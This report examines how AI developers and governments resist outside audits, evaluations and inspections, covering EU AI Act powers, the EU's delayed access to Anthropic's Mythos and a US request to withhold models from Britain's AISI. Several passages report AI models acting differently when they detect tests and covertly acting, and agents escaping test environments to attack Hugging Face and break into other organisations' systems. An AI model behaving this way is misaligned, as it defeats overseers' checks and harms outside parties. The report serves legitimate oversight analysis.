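# How AI developers and states can resist outside audits, inspections and shutdown orders

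## What outside oversight of AI requires, and how it can be resisted

Outside oversight of AI is any check on an AI developer or its systems by a body that the developer does not control. That body may be a regulator such as the European Commission (the European Union's executive), a government testing body such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a non-profit research group such as METR, a court, or another state. Checks can take several forms. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. An audit compares a developer's claims or practices with a standard, using records, interviews and tests. In an inspection, an authority enters premises or systems to examine them, with or without notice.

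Audits, inspections and shutdown orders all depend on access, which the developer usually controls. The developer owns or rents the machines the model runs on and employs the people who know how it was built, so the developer, or the government behind it, can often decide how much an overseer learns. Resistance here means acts by people and institutions, such as executives, lawyers and ministries. An AI model can also make a test unreliable, for instance by behaving better when it detects one, but that is a measurement problem, and it matters here only because it changes what overseers ask for.

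### What an overseer can ask for

The least intrusive request an auditor can make is for documents, such as safety policies, test results and minutes of the meetings at which managers approved a release. An auditor can use them to check whether a company has a policy and whether its documents contradict one another, but not whether anyone followed the policy. Some documents only give the company's assurances, which the auditor has to take on trust. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) mentions OpenAI's assurance to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

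An evaluator with black-box access can only send a model inputs and see its outputs. What the evaluator can learn this way depends heavily on which version of the model they get. Someone who tests only the product on sale cannot easily tell a model that lacks a dangerous skill from one that has the skill but refuses to show it. Evaluators therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, which has not had the training that makes a model refuse, for safety filters that they can switch off, and for the chain of thought, the text in which a model works towards its answer. With these they can prove that a dangerous ability exists, but not that it is absent, because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, doubts in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that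 the results reveal much outside the settings of the test.

White-box access lets an evaluator examine a model's internal workings, including its weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer). The evaluator can also retrain the model a little to see whether an ability the developer trained away comes back. Grey-box access lies in between, and might show the evaluator, say, the probability the model gives to each possible next word. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an auditor who suspects that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. Instead of only comparing many conversations from outside, an auditor with white-box access can check whether the model's activations represent a user as conservative or liberal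 at all. If they don't, that is much stronger evidence that the model won't pander. Methods for reading a model's internals are still imperfect, though, and a clean result for one model doesn't show what else the company is running.

Logs and training records help with that last gap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, a verifier re-runs a sample of the declared work, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden training run. Done well, this can expose an undeclared model. But the re-runs need a computing facility that both sides trust, which the paper acknowledges is difficult to achieve, and ordinary logs are reliable only if whoever keeps them is honest.

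Interviews with staff show how people made decisions in practice, which the minutes may hide. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR wants any investigation of an incident to include interviews, transcripts and a study of the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. But employees know only their own part of the work, and they may hold back for fear of losing their jobs.

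Inspectors who can enter offices and data centres can count chips and install cameras, and if they arrive without notice, the operator has little time to hide evidence. These inspections need no new technology. But a rack of chips looks much the same whatever it is computing, and inspectors can only visit sites they know about.

An order to restrict or switch off a model is the strongest form of oversight. Its purpose is to stop harm, whereas weaker measures mainly give the overseer information. The order works only on copies the developer controls, so anyone else who has the weights can keep running the model.

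Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, combine most of these requests into four levels of assurance:

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can catch | What the auditor misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks of black-box access, some documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Any intentional concealment |
| 2 | Months of grey-box access, samples of logs, interviews | Sloppiness, hand-picked test results | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
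| 3 | Years of white-box access, full records, all relevant staff | Most concealment, large undisclosed runs | Compromised monitoring, collusion among several parties |
| 4 | Continuous checks, tamper-evident logs, short-notice visits | Deliberate deception, even small hidden runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

They guess, with a lot of uncertainty, that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and that the top two levels would cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they judged that only level 1 was achievable immediately, and that level 4 could be achieved in late 2027 if investment began soon. Auditors assume at levels 1 and 2, but not at higher levels, that the company is not actively deceiving them. Almost all current oversight is at or below level 2, so a developer that set out to deceive its auditors would probably succeed.

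### Is black-box access enough?

In January 2024, as far as was publicly known, outside checks on the leading proprietary models relied on prompts and answers plus some general documentation. Casper and colleagues argued that month that this could not support a rigorous audit. Testers have to guess which inputs matter, so they miss rare failures, including backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour). They also can't study the model separately from the filters around it. And a developer that knows the tests can adjust the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

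With white-box access, which includes the model's weights, auditors can use software to calculate which change to an input will push the model towards failure, instead of trying one input after another as black-box testers must. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing them on an open model and then using them on those two. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to code, training data, documentation and the results of internal tests.

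*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (October 2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It lists the merits of such access, which works on any system regardless of design, shows how the system would behave in practice, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The opposing view, that black-box access is not enough when the stakes are high, is largely compatible with calling it a minimum. The disagreement is over whether auditors must justify asking for the weights or developers must justify withholding them.

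Practice changed slowly, and Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators still had only black-box access at the end of 2025. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 got only about a week.

Evaluators gained a new reason to seek white-box access when models began to recognise tests, which evaluators call "evaluation awareness". Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's model o3. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages about a possible test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. Ordinary black-box access does not allow this kind of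 editing. Reading the chain of thought can also miss evaluation awareness. When Anthropic examined the activations of Claude Mythos Preview, it found unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, against 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words.

Apollo Research is itself an outside evaluator, so it has a stake in the answer. The Mythos figures are the developer's own, but if anything this supports the argument, because no outsider could check them without the same access. Apollo now asks that outside evaluators get whatever the developer's own testers had, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. OpenAI has moved some way in that direction. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer Zvi, describes agreements that the company signed in November 2026 with four outside assessors, one of whom will analyse model internals. The agreements give them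 some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use. Zvi judges that this falls short of an earlier pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer with access close to that of staff.

### Where access comes from

Most access that outside evaluators have today depends on the developer's consent. In late September 2026 the heads of six American technology companies signed a White House document in which they voluntarily committed to working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Voluntary access is quick to arrange and needs no statute, but it lets the developer choose the assessor, set the scope and end the arrangement. Evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill and sometimes on their money, which is why NPR describes the relationship as lopsided.

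At least on paper, legal power removes a developer's choice about whether to grant access. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to demand access to a general-purpose AI model (one able to do a wide range of tasks), including its weights.

An overseer can also collect information without the developer's help. It can test products on public sale, talk to whistleblowers, or follow the trade in AI chips. States can use their own satellites, sensors and intelligence services, which arms-control specialists call national technical means. Scher and Thiergart are cautious about how much these can detect. Secret data centres may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, so that no single building stands out. They would rather track the chips, because the supply chain for them is narrow.

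### Five forms of resistance and four means

A developer or a government that does not want a check can respond in five ways:

1. **Refusing.** The overseer gets no access, or none to the item that matters.
2. **Delaying.** Access comes, but after the decision that it should have informed. A test that ends a month after release protects nobody during that month.
3. **Narrowing.** The overseer gets in but sees fewer versions, has less time, may ask fewer questions or may not publish the answers. A one-week evaluation is narrow in effect even if the only cause is a release date.
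4. **Misleading.** The developer supplies false or selected information, or a test version that differs from the one customers use.
5. **Removing the overseer's authority.** Someone changes the law, ends the mandate or hands the job to a friendlier body.

Refusing outside oversight and narrowing it somewhat resemble what military writers call anti-access, which keeps an opponent out of a region, and area denial, which limits what the opponent can do once there.

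A developer can restrict access through software as well as contracts, because it controls the system. The owner of a hosted model can easily shut someone out, as Anthropic did in August 2025 when it revoked OpenAI's access to its Claude models for breach of its terms of service, according to Cybernews' *Anthropic pulls the plug on OpenAI's access to Claude models*. OpenAI was a rival in this case, not an overseer, and Anthropic said that access for safety evaluations would continue.

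Contracts are the usual legal means of resisting outside oversight. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites one that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

Organisational resistance to oversight works through staff, schedules and internal rules, and is hard to prove. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes that account. Whoever is right, the dismissals may discourage other employees from talking to outsiders.

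AI developers can resist oversight politically by trying to influence the rules. While the EU was drafting its AI Act in 2021, Google argued in its lobbying that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

### Contesting, obstruction and good reasons to limit access

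Much resistance to outside oversight can be proper. Contesting a demand means challenging it openly through courts, objections or negotiation, as when a company sues to overturn it and complies if it loses. Obstruction means defeating a lawful demand by refusal, concealment, false information or deliberate delay. For example, a company might hand over half the records and claim they are complete.

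EU rules allow an AI developer to contest oversight but not to mislead the regulator. A developer may object to the experts appointed to test its model, and it has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before it can be fined. Its answer must be correct, complete and not misleading, and the European Commission can reopen a closed case if its decision relied on incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

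Two kinds of case remain hard to judge. A sincere appeal can look identical to a stalling tactic for months. And where access depends on the developer's consent, refusing it isn't obstruction, because there is no lawful demand to defeat. Borrowing a remedy from financial auditing, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company withholds something without adequate justification.

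Developers most often cite trade secrets as their reason for limiting outside access. The danger is real, because researchers can work out details of a model's size and architecture from its output probabilities alone. But the same details may bear on how risky the model is, and Reuters reports that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. Theft of a model's weights is more serious, because the thief can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Privacy law restricts who may see some training data, and export controls, imposed for national security, can bar foreign nationals from certain information. A developer may also have grounds to distrust the assessor, who might work for a competitor too or answer to a government with an interest in the result.

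Most of these reasons affect how an overseer should get access, and only rarely whether it should get any. An evaluator can run analyses through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or work in a secure room on the developer's premises. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a bigger source of leaks than evaluators, given how regularly AI companies recruit from one another. The technical safeguards are still immature. Anthropic and AISI have tried a system that protects the model from the evaluator and the test from the developer, but only on small models outside commercial use. For the largest models, evaluators are left with supervised work on site, and the supervisors may be the developer's own staff.

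## The European Union's wait to test Claude Mythos

Between April and September 2026, the European Union tried to get access to Claude Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. The European Commission needed Anthropic's consent until 2 August, when it gained the power under the EU's AI Act to demand access and fine developers that refused.

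### Talks from April to September

Anthropic announced Mythos in April and, through its Project Glasswing programme, gave it only to selected organisations so they could find and repair flaws before criminals had a similar tool. AISI was among the first bodies outside the United States to test the model, but no EU institution had access. On 4 May, thirty members of the European Parliament wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They wanted access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to InfoCom's *Ευρωβουλευτές ζητούν ευρωπαϊκό σχέδιο απέναντι σε AI hacking κινδύνους* (2026).

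Two days later the Parliament's internal market committee held a hearing on the subject. Anthropic declined to attend, citing short notice, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Lucilla Sioli, who directs the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models), told the committee that talks with Anthropic had not yet led to access.

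OpenAI then offered the Commission its own cyber model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told a press briefing that OpenAI had come forward by itself, whereas after "four to five meetings" with Anthropic he could not yet speculate about access. OpenAI's offer also had a commercial side, and LaCasse notes that Anthropic's competitors were presenting themselves as alternatives.

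It is unclear whether Anthropic had refused anything by then, because the Commission would not say whether it had asked for access. When a journalist asked directly, Regnier replied only that the outcome with OpenAI would be ideal for the Anthropic talks too. On 7 May he had said that this was not a question of access or no access, according to Report's *ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos* (2026). Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026), published on 28 May, reported a plan to ask. Commission officials were due to meet the company in San Francisco that day, and Anthropic offered access three days later. Anthropic may therefore have resisted for nearly two months, or the Commission may not have made a clear request until the end of May.

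Anthropic has said little to explain its side. It attributed the limited release in April to the danger of the model falling into the wrong hands, and in July its representative told the Parliament that the company welcomed its "constructive conversations" with the AI Office, the Commission and ENISA. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested in The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that Anthropic may have wanted only the best outside testers, with as little bureaucracy and risk of leaks as possible. AISI had a track record, he said, while the AI Office was "an unknown quantity". That would be a fair reason to start with AISI, but a weaker one to keep the AI Office waiting, because the office can't build a track record without models to test.

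The offer of 31 May did not lead to access for more than three months. At first the two sides discussed how ENISA would keep the model secure, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. In June an ENISA spokesman said it had not used the access because the terms were not settled, according to Pulcini's *Enisa e Anthropic negoziano ancora accesso a Mythos AI*. The US government then restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most capable models. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that the offer had not yet led to "effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

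The Parliament's committee finally questioned Anthropic on 14 July. It had asked for Sarah Heck, the company's head of public policy, but Anthropic sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff. White, in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*, quotes the Dutch member Kim van Sparrentak as concluding that Anthropic "doesn't care about Europe". Members also complained that a technical expert might be unable to answer policy questions, according to SC Media's *European lawmakers criticize Anthropic for AI policy hearing representation*. Sending Greenberg was a mild form of narrowing, because the committee got its hearing but not with the person who could speak for the company on access.

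On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5, the version Anthropic had released in June, and was testing it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) describes the months after the offer as wrangling over the type and scope of access, which the American restrictions complicated further. Anthropic declined to comment. Regnier did not give the terms of access, so it is unclear whether ENISA has more than black-box access.

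### How long was the wait?

The length of the delay depends on the starting point:

| Starting point | Days until 10 September |
|---|---|
| Anthropic announces Mythos (April) | 133 to 162, depending on the day in April |
| Anthropic offers ENISA access (31 May) | 102 |
| Selected partners get Mythos 5 (about 9 June) | 93 |
| The Commission's enforcement powers begin (2 August) | 39 |
| Mythos 5.1 appears (1 September) | 9 |

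The fairest figure for the wait is probably 93 days, because it concerns the version that ENISA tested. It is an upper limit, since ENISA may have started testing some days before the Commission confirmed it. At 93 days, the wait was more than three times the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice suggests for most evaluations.

Mythos 5 was the newest model in its line for 84 days. Anthropic had replaced it by the time the Commission announced that ENISA was testing it, and Regnier said that ENISA would not get Mythos 5.1. AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 either, according to a person who spoke to Bloomberg. European consumers also had to wait for an earlier model, Claude 3 Opus. They waited 71 days for the web version while the model ranked first on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of overall model ability.

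ENISA got access to OpenAI's model much faster. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. ENISA had it by 10 September, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA could therefore take in a powerful model within about a week when the developer was willing and no government obstructed access. The comparison doesn't show that Anthropic caused the whole Mythos delay, because Washington's restrictions account for some of it and ENISA may have been better prepared in September than in June.

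It is unclear how much harm the delay did. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the May hearing that the lack of access was no "doomsday", because companies were already finding and repairing flaws with less sophisticated models. Testing an older model is still worthwhile if customers still use it, and it gives the testers practice. But such testing comes too late to influence the release, and if the EU has to negotiate for three months over every version and Anthropic replaces versions just as quickly, ENISA will always be one model behind. An agreement that automatically covers successor models would help more than faster talks. Sioli told the July hearing that a new EU action plan on cybersecurity and AI contains a blueprint for organising access, which might become the basis for such an agreement.

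### What the Commission can demand

The AI Act gives the Commission a series of powers over developers of general-purpose models, each stronger than the one before.

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act addresses the simplest form of refusal, in which a developer withholds documents. It lets the European Commission request the documents that the Act requires the developer to keep, plus any other information needed to judge compliance. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first, and a scientific panel can also prompt a request, according to Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024).

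If the documents don't settle the matter, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model to assess compliance or investigate a systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). The European Commission's *Article 92* lists access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. To address both refusal and delay, the Commission must set a deadline for giving access and state the fines for failing to do so, as Blue Note Logic's *Power to conduct evaluations* shows. Article 92 would have been the obvious tool for Mythos, but the power belongs to the Commission, not ENISA, and the Commission credited ENISA's access to "constructive engagement" with the company.

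A developer might admit the evaluators and then ignore their findings. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to require the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk about which an evaluation has raised serious concern, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Article 101 enforces these rules with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. Mondaq lists ignoring a request, giving incomplete or misleading answers and obstructing an evaluation among the grounds for a fine. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million. That is far more than even the most thorough audit would cost, but it may not exceed the value of a few months' head start over a competitor.

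Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 fills in the practical details. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, and much of it reads like a list of the ways in which a developer could comply on paper while giving evaluators very little:

| What the regulation provides | Form of resistance it answers |
|---|---|
| The Commission may ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have, including model weights and the machines that host the model | Narrowing |
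| The developer may not impose constraints that "materially impede" an appropriate evaluation, and the Commission may set minimum speeds and capacity | Narrowing, for instance through a connection too slow for serious testing |
| The Commission may have the developer switch off logs that record what the evaluators do | Misleading, because a developer that can watch the tests can adjust the model to pass them |
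| Every access decision sets a time limit, and the developer must also act "without undue delay" | Delaying |
| In urgent cases the Commission may order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market | Delaying, when a long dispute would leave a dangerous model on sale |
| If a company doesn't justify its claims of secrecy document by document when asked, the Commission may treat the documents as not secret | Narrowing through excessive redaction |
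| The five-year deadline for imposing a fine restarts with each request, up to a limit of ten years, and stops running while the case is before the EU's Court of Justice | Delaying through litigation |

The clause on employee-level access comes close to meeting Apollo Research's demand for the same access as the developer's own testers. But the European Commission must keep the access "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", so a developer could argue in court that a given test doesn't need the weights. Under the clause on logging, the Commission may have logs switched off only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require, because logs also help a developer notice a theft.

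Interim measures are the closest these rules come to an emergency shutdown order. To impose them, the Commission needs only to find prima facie (first-sight) evidence of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

When the Commission appoints outside experts, it has to consider whether they had a contract with any AI developer in at least the previous 12 months. A strict reading of this rule could exclude the most competent people, because the evaluators who know the leading models best have often worked for the models' developers. A developer can object to an expert, but this is a poor way to stall a test because the Commission may end the appointment on that ground only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert is unsuitable.

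The draft of March 2026 already included access to the weights and the hosting machines, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. The final text keeps that access for the Commission and gives developers 21 days to answer preliminary findings, up from at least 14 in the draft.

Two weaknesses remain. The powers Mondaq describes to enter premises and interview people apply to certain AI systems, such as those a developer builds on its own model, but not to the general-purpose models themselves. To examine those models, the Commission has to rely on what the developer hands over or gives it access to. The second weakness is that no clause can protect the Commission's authority, because the EU's legislators can change the Act and other governments can press them to do so.

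### Requests for information, and agents that escaped their tests

The Commission did not rush to use its strongest powers. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, informal "technical compliance dialogues" remain its first choice, and formal powers are for cases where dialogue is not enough. A staff shortage may be another reason for caution. LaCasse cites an April Politico report that officials in the AI Office thought the office was understaffed.

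The first formal requests for information went out in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq. The earlier date is more likely because Mätzler's firm represents developers before the AI Office, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had already used its new powers that week.

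One set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models. It asked how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how they monitor it after release, how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations. Virkkunen later explained in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* that the Act requires developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them and to monitor them after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers didn't get a request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them. This rewards companies for talking to the regulator, but informal answers probably don't carry the same risk of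 a fine.

Sources differ on whether a company could be fined for ignoring the Commission's first request. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. Mondaq treats ignoring a request as grounds for a fine, whereas Euractiv says the Commission sends a second request and can fine a company only if that one also goes unanswered. If Euractiv is right, a company could gain some weeks by ignoring the first request. In October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

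The more serious questions concerned incidents from the summer. In July, agents running on OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during testing. Bloomberg reports that in October the Commission asked both companies about the incidents. ECO reports that Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the Commission had sent them further questions on Friday 6 November. She said the companies had filed the incident reports the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

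Nothing in her account amounts to obstruction. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. This limits what Article 91 can achieve, because a request for information produces only what the company knows and chooses to disclose. To learn more, the Commission would have to evaluate the models under Article 92 or examine the systems the agents ran on.

It is also disputed whether the Act covers such tests. The models were not serving customers when they escaped, and the Act contains exemptions for research, so OpenAI or Anthropic could argue that an accident inside a test is a research matter until the model goes on sale. But Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, and *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) likewise describes a power to evaluate models before release. The Commission's position has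 some support in existing duties, because developers must notify the Commission as soon as they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, which can be long before release. According to the people who spoke to Bloomberg, one possible way around the exemptions is to treat the escapes as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

If the research exemption is broad, a developer could keep its riskiest work away from the Commission by using a model internally for longer before selling it.

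On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. By then, 124 days had passed since the powers took effect, and nearly five months since the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission spent some of that time giving the companies a proper chance to answer. Politics may slow the next step. Bloomberg expects the probes to raise tensions with the United States, whose president has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American firms.

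### Staying out of the European market

A developer that doesn't want to answer to the Commission can also choose not to offer its model in the EU. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a technical report from the research institute GovAI, covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these releases, 11% (about 41) came later to the EU than to the United States or did not come at all. The figure for the UK was 7%. Meta delayed or withheld the largest share in the EU, about 26% of its releases.

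The report tentatively names regulation as the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases across both markets. In nine others it names causes such as a shortage of computing capacity or missing language support. The main obstacle was data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. This is fairly good evidence that regulation keeps some models out of Europe, at least for a while, but much weaker evidence that companies stay away to escape oversight. A company that waits until the rules are clear and then releases its model has accepted the regulator's authority. The UK has broadly similar data protection law but saw fewer delays, which the report attributes to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification of the rules. If so, regulators could avoid some of the delays by explaining earlier what they expect. The report's information about causes also comes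 from public sources, and a company whose product isn't ready has an incentive to blame the regulator.

The report finds no strong evidence that the AI Act has kept any model out of the EU. Delays became less frequent over time, and in the first five months of 2026 the four companies did not delay or withhold any public release there. But the data end in May, before the Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so they can't show how developers will react to a demand for their weights.

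In those months, developers began restricted releases, giving models such as Mythos and GPT-5.5 Cyber only to organisations they had approved. For security reasons, Europeans do not have access to these models, and neither does almost anyone else. The report suggests that American national security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation.

Restricted releases also weaken the Commission's position. Losing the EU market is a serious threat to a company with a model on general sale, which is presumably why companies have rarely stayed out of it for long. It matters much less to a developer that never planned to sell its model widely in Europe. Keeping such a model off the European market also does little about the danger that made the EU want to test Mythos, because the model can still break into European computers from a server in the United States.

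## The American request to withhold new models from Britain's testers

In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI, Britain's testing body, until American officials had reviewed them. AISI could only ask the developers for access, because it has never had the legal power to demand a model. The European Commission had gained that power a few weeks earlier.

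### Testing by agreement

The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. AISI describes itself as a research organisation within government, and it isn't a regulator. Under voluntary agreements, the leading developers let it test models before release, while they can still fix the problems it finds. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit this testing with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. They also point out that AISI cannot compel a company to share a model, and that only legislation could change this.

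The arrangement worked well for nearly three years. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a few organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But AISI has no right of access to the next version of a model it has already tested, and a developer that refuses access faces no fine.

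Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, had already warned in July that Britain risked having its access to technologies such as AI cut off "at the whim of its partners", according to the committee's *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities*.

### The events of September

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without AISI having tested it. This was the first time it had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee. In the letter, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, he wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of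 the US had access to the model". He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. That week the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, argued at the United Nations that AISI should have a leading role in AI safety. On 23 September his foreign secretary told the Security Council that AISI worked "hand in glove with the United States", according to FCDO's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

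Politico reported the White House request the next day. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September, according to Business Standard.

ITPro understood the request to cover the models launched on 22 September, while CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* mentions only "new models". Those three models were already out when Politico published. If the White House made its request earlier in the month, AISI may have missed its chance to test them before release. If the request came that week, it affected later models instead.

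### How much is confirmed?

| Claim | Who vouches for it | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| AISI did not test Mythos 5.1 before release | De Zoete, in writing; Anthropic's announcement limited the model to American organisations | Confirmed |
| AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release | De Zoete and a Cabinet Office spokesperson | Confirmed on the British side |
| The White House asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI | Two unnamed people who spoke to Politico, one of them a senior American official; an unnamed British official who spoke to Bloomberg | Very probably true |
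| The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director | Politico's sources | Plausible |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request | Nobody on record | Unproven |

No named official has confirmed the request, but the evidence for it is good. The American official defended the policy, which suggests that it existed. The British official confirmed the story even though it embarrassed a government that was promoting AISI in New York. There was also a precedent in June, when the same White House office asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners, according to a single source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

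The evidence that the request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1 from AISI is weaker. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* presents the request as the reason Anthropic shut AISI out. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) repeats only Politico's judgement that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far. When Anthropic announced the model, it said it was coordinating with the US government to expand access to international partners. That suggests the US government had a say in who got access, but Anthropic has not said why it left AISI out.

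The senior American official also told Politico that the policy had been to review "every new frontier model" first. This appears to conflict with the test of GPT-6 Astra, unless American reviewers had finished reviewing Astra before AISI got it. The White House may have applied the policy less consistently than the official claimed.

### Three sets of reasons

The official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared their models with partners. This is a serious reason when a model is good at finding security flaws, because whoever has it first can repair their own systems before others learn how to attack them. But AISI belongs to a close ally, and private American organisations already had Mythos 5.1. The argument is also weaker for a model about to go on general sale, since everyone abroad will have it on release day anyway. Sharing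 such a model early could still pose an added risk because evaluators sometimes get a version with fewer safeguards than the public one.

The American request could end pre-release testing abroad, because an American review could easily use up all the time available. According to Semafor, the White House has an unpublished framework that asks developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. If American reviewers took all 30 days, a foreign evaluator that had to wait for them would get the model on the day it came out. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports a British fear that only Washington would end up reviewing the most advanced models.

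enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic had to choose between withholding their models from AISI and angering the White House. They were formally free to refuse. When CNBC reported in July that the government would have to approve the companies' lists of partners, a White House official replied that participation was "voluntary", according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. But in June the government had used export controls to cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models, so both companies knew that an order could follow a request, while AISI had no comparable threat to make.

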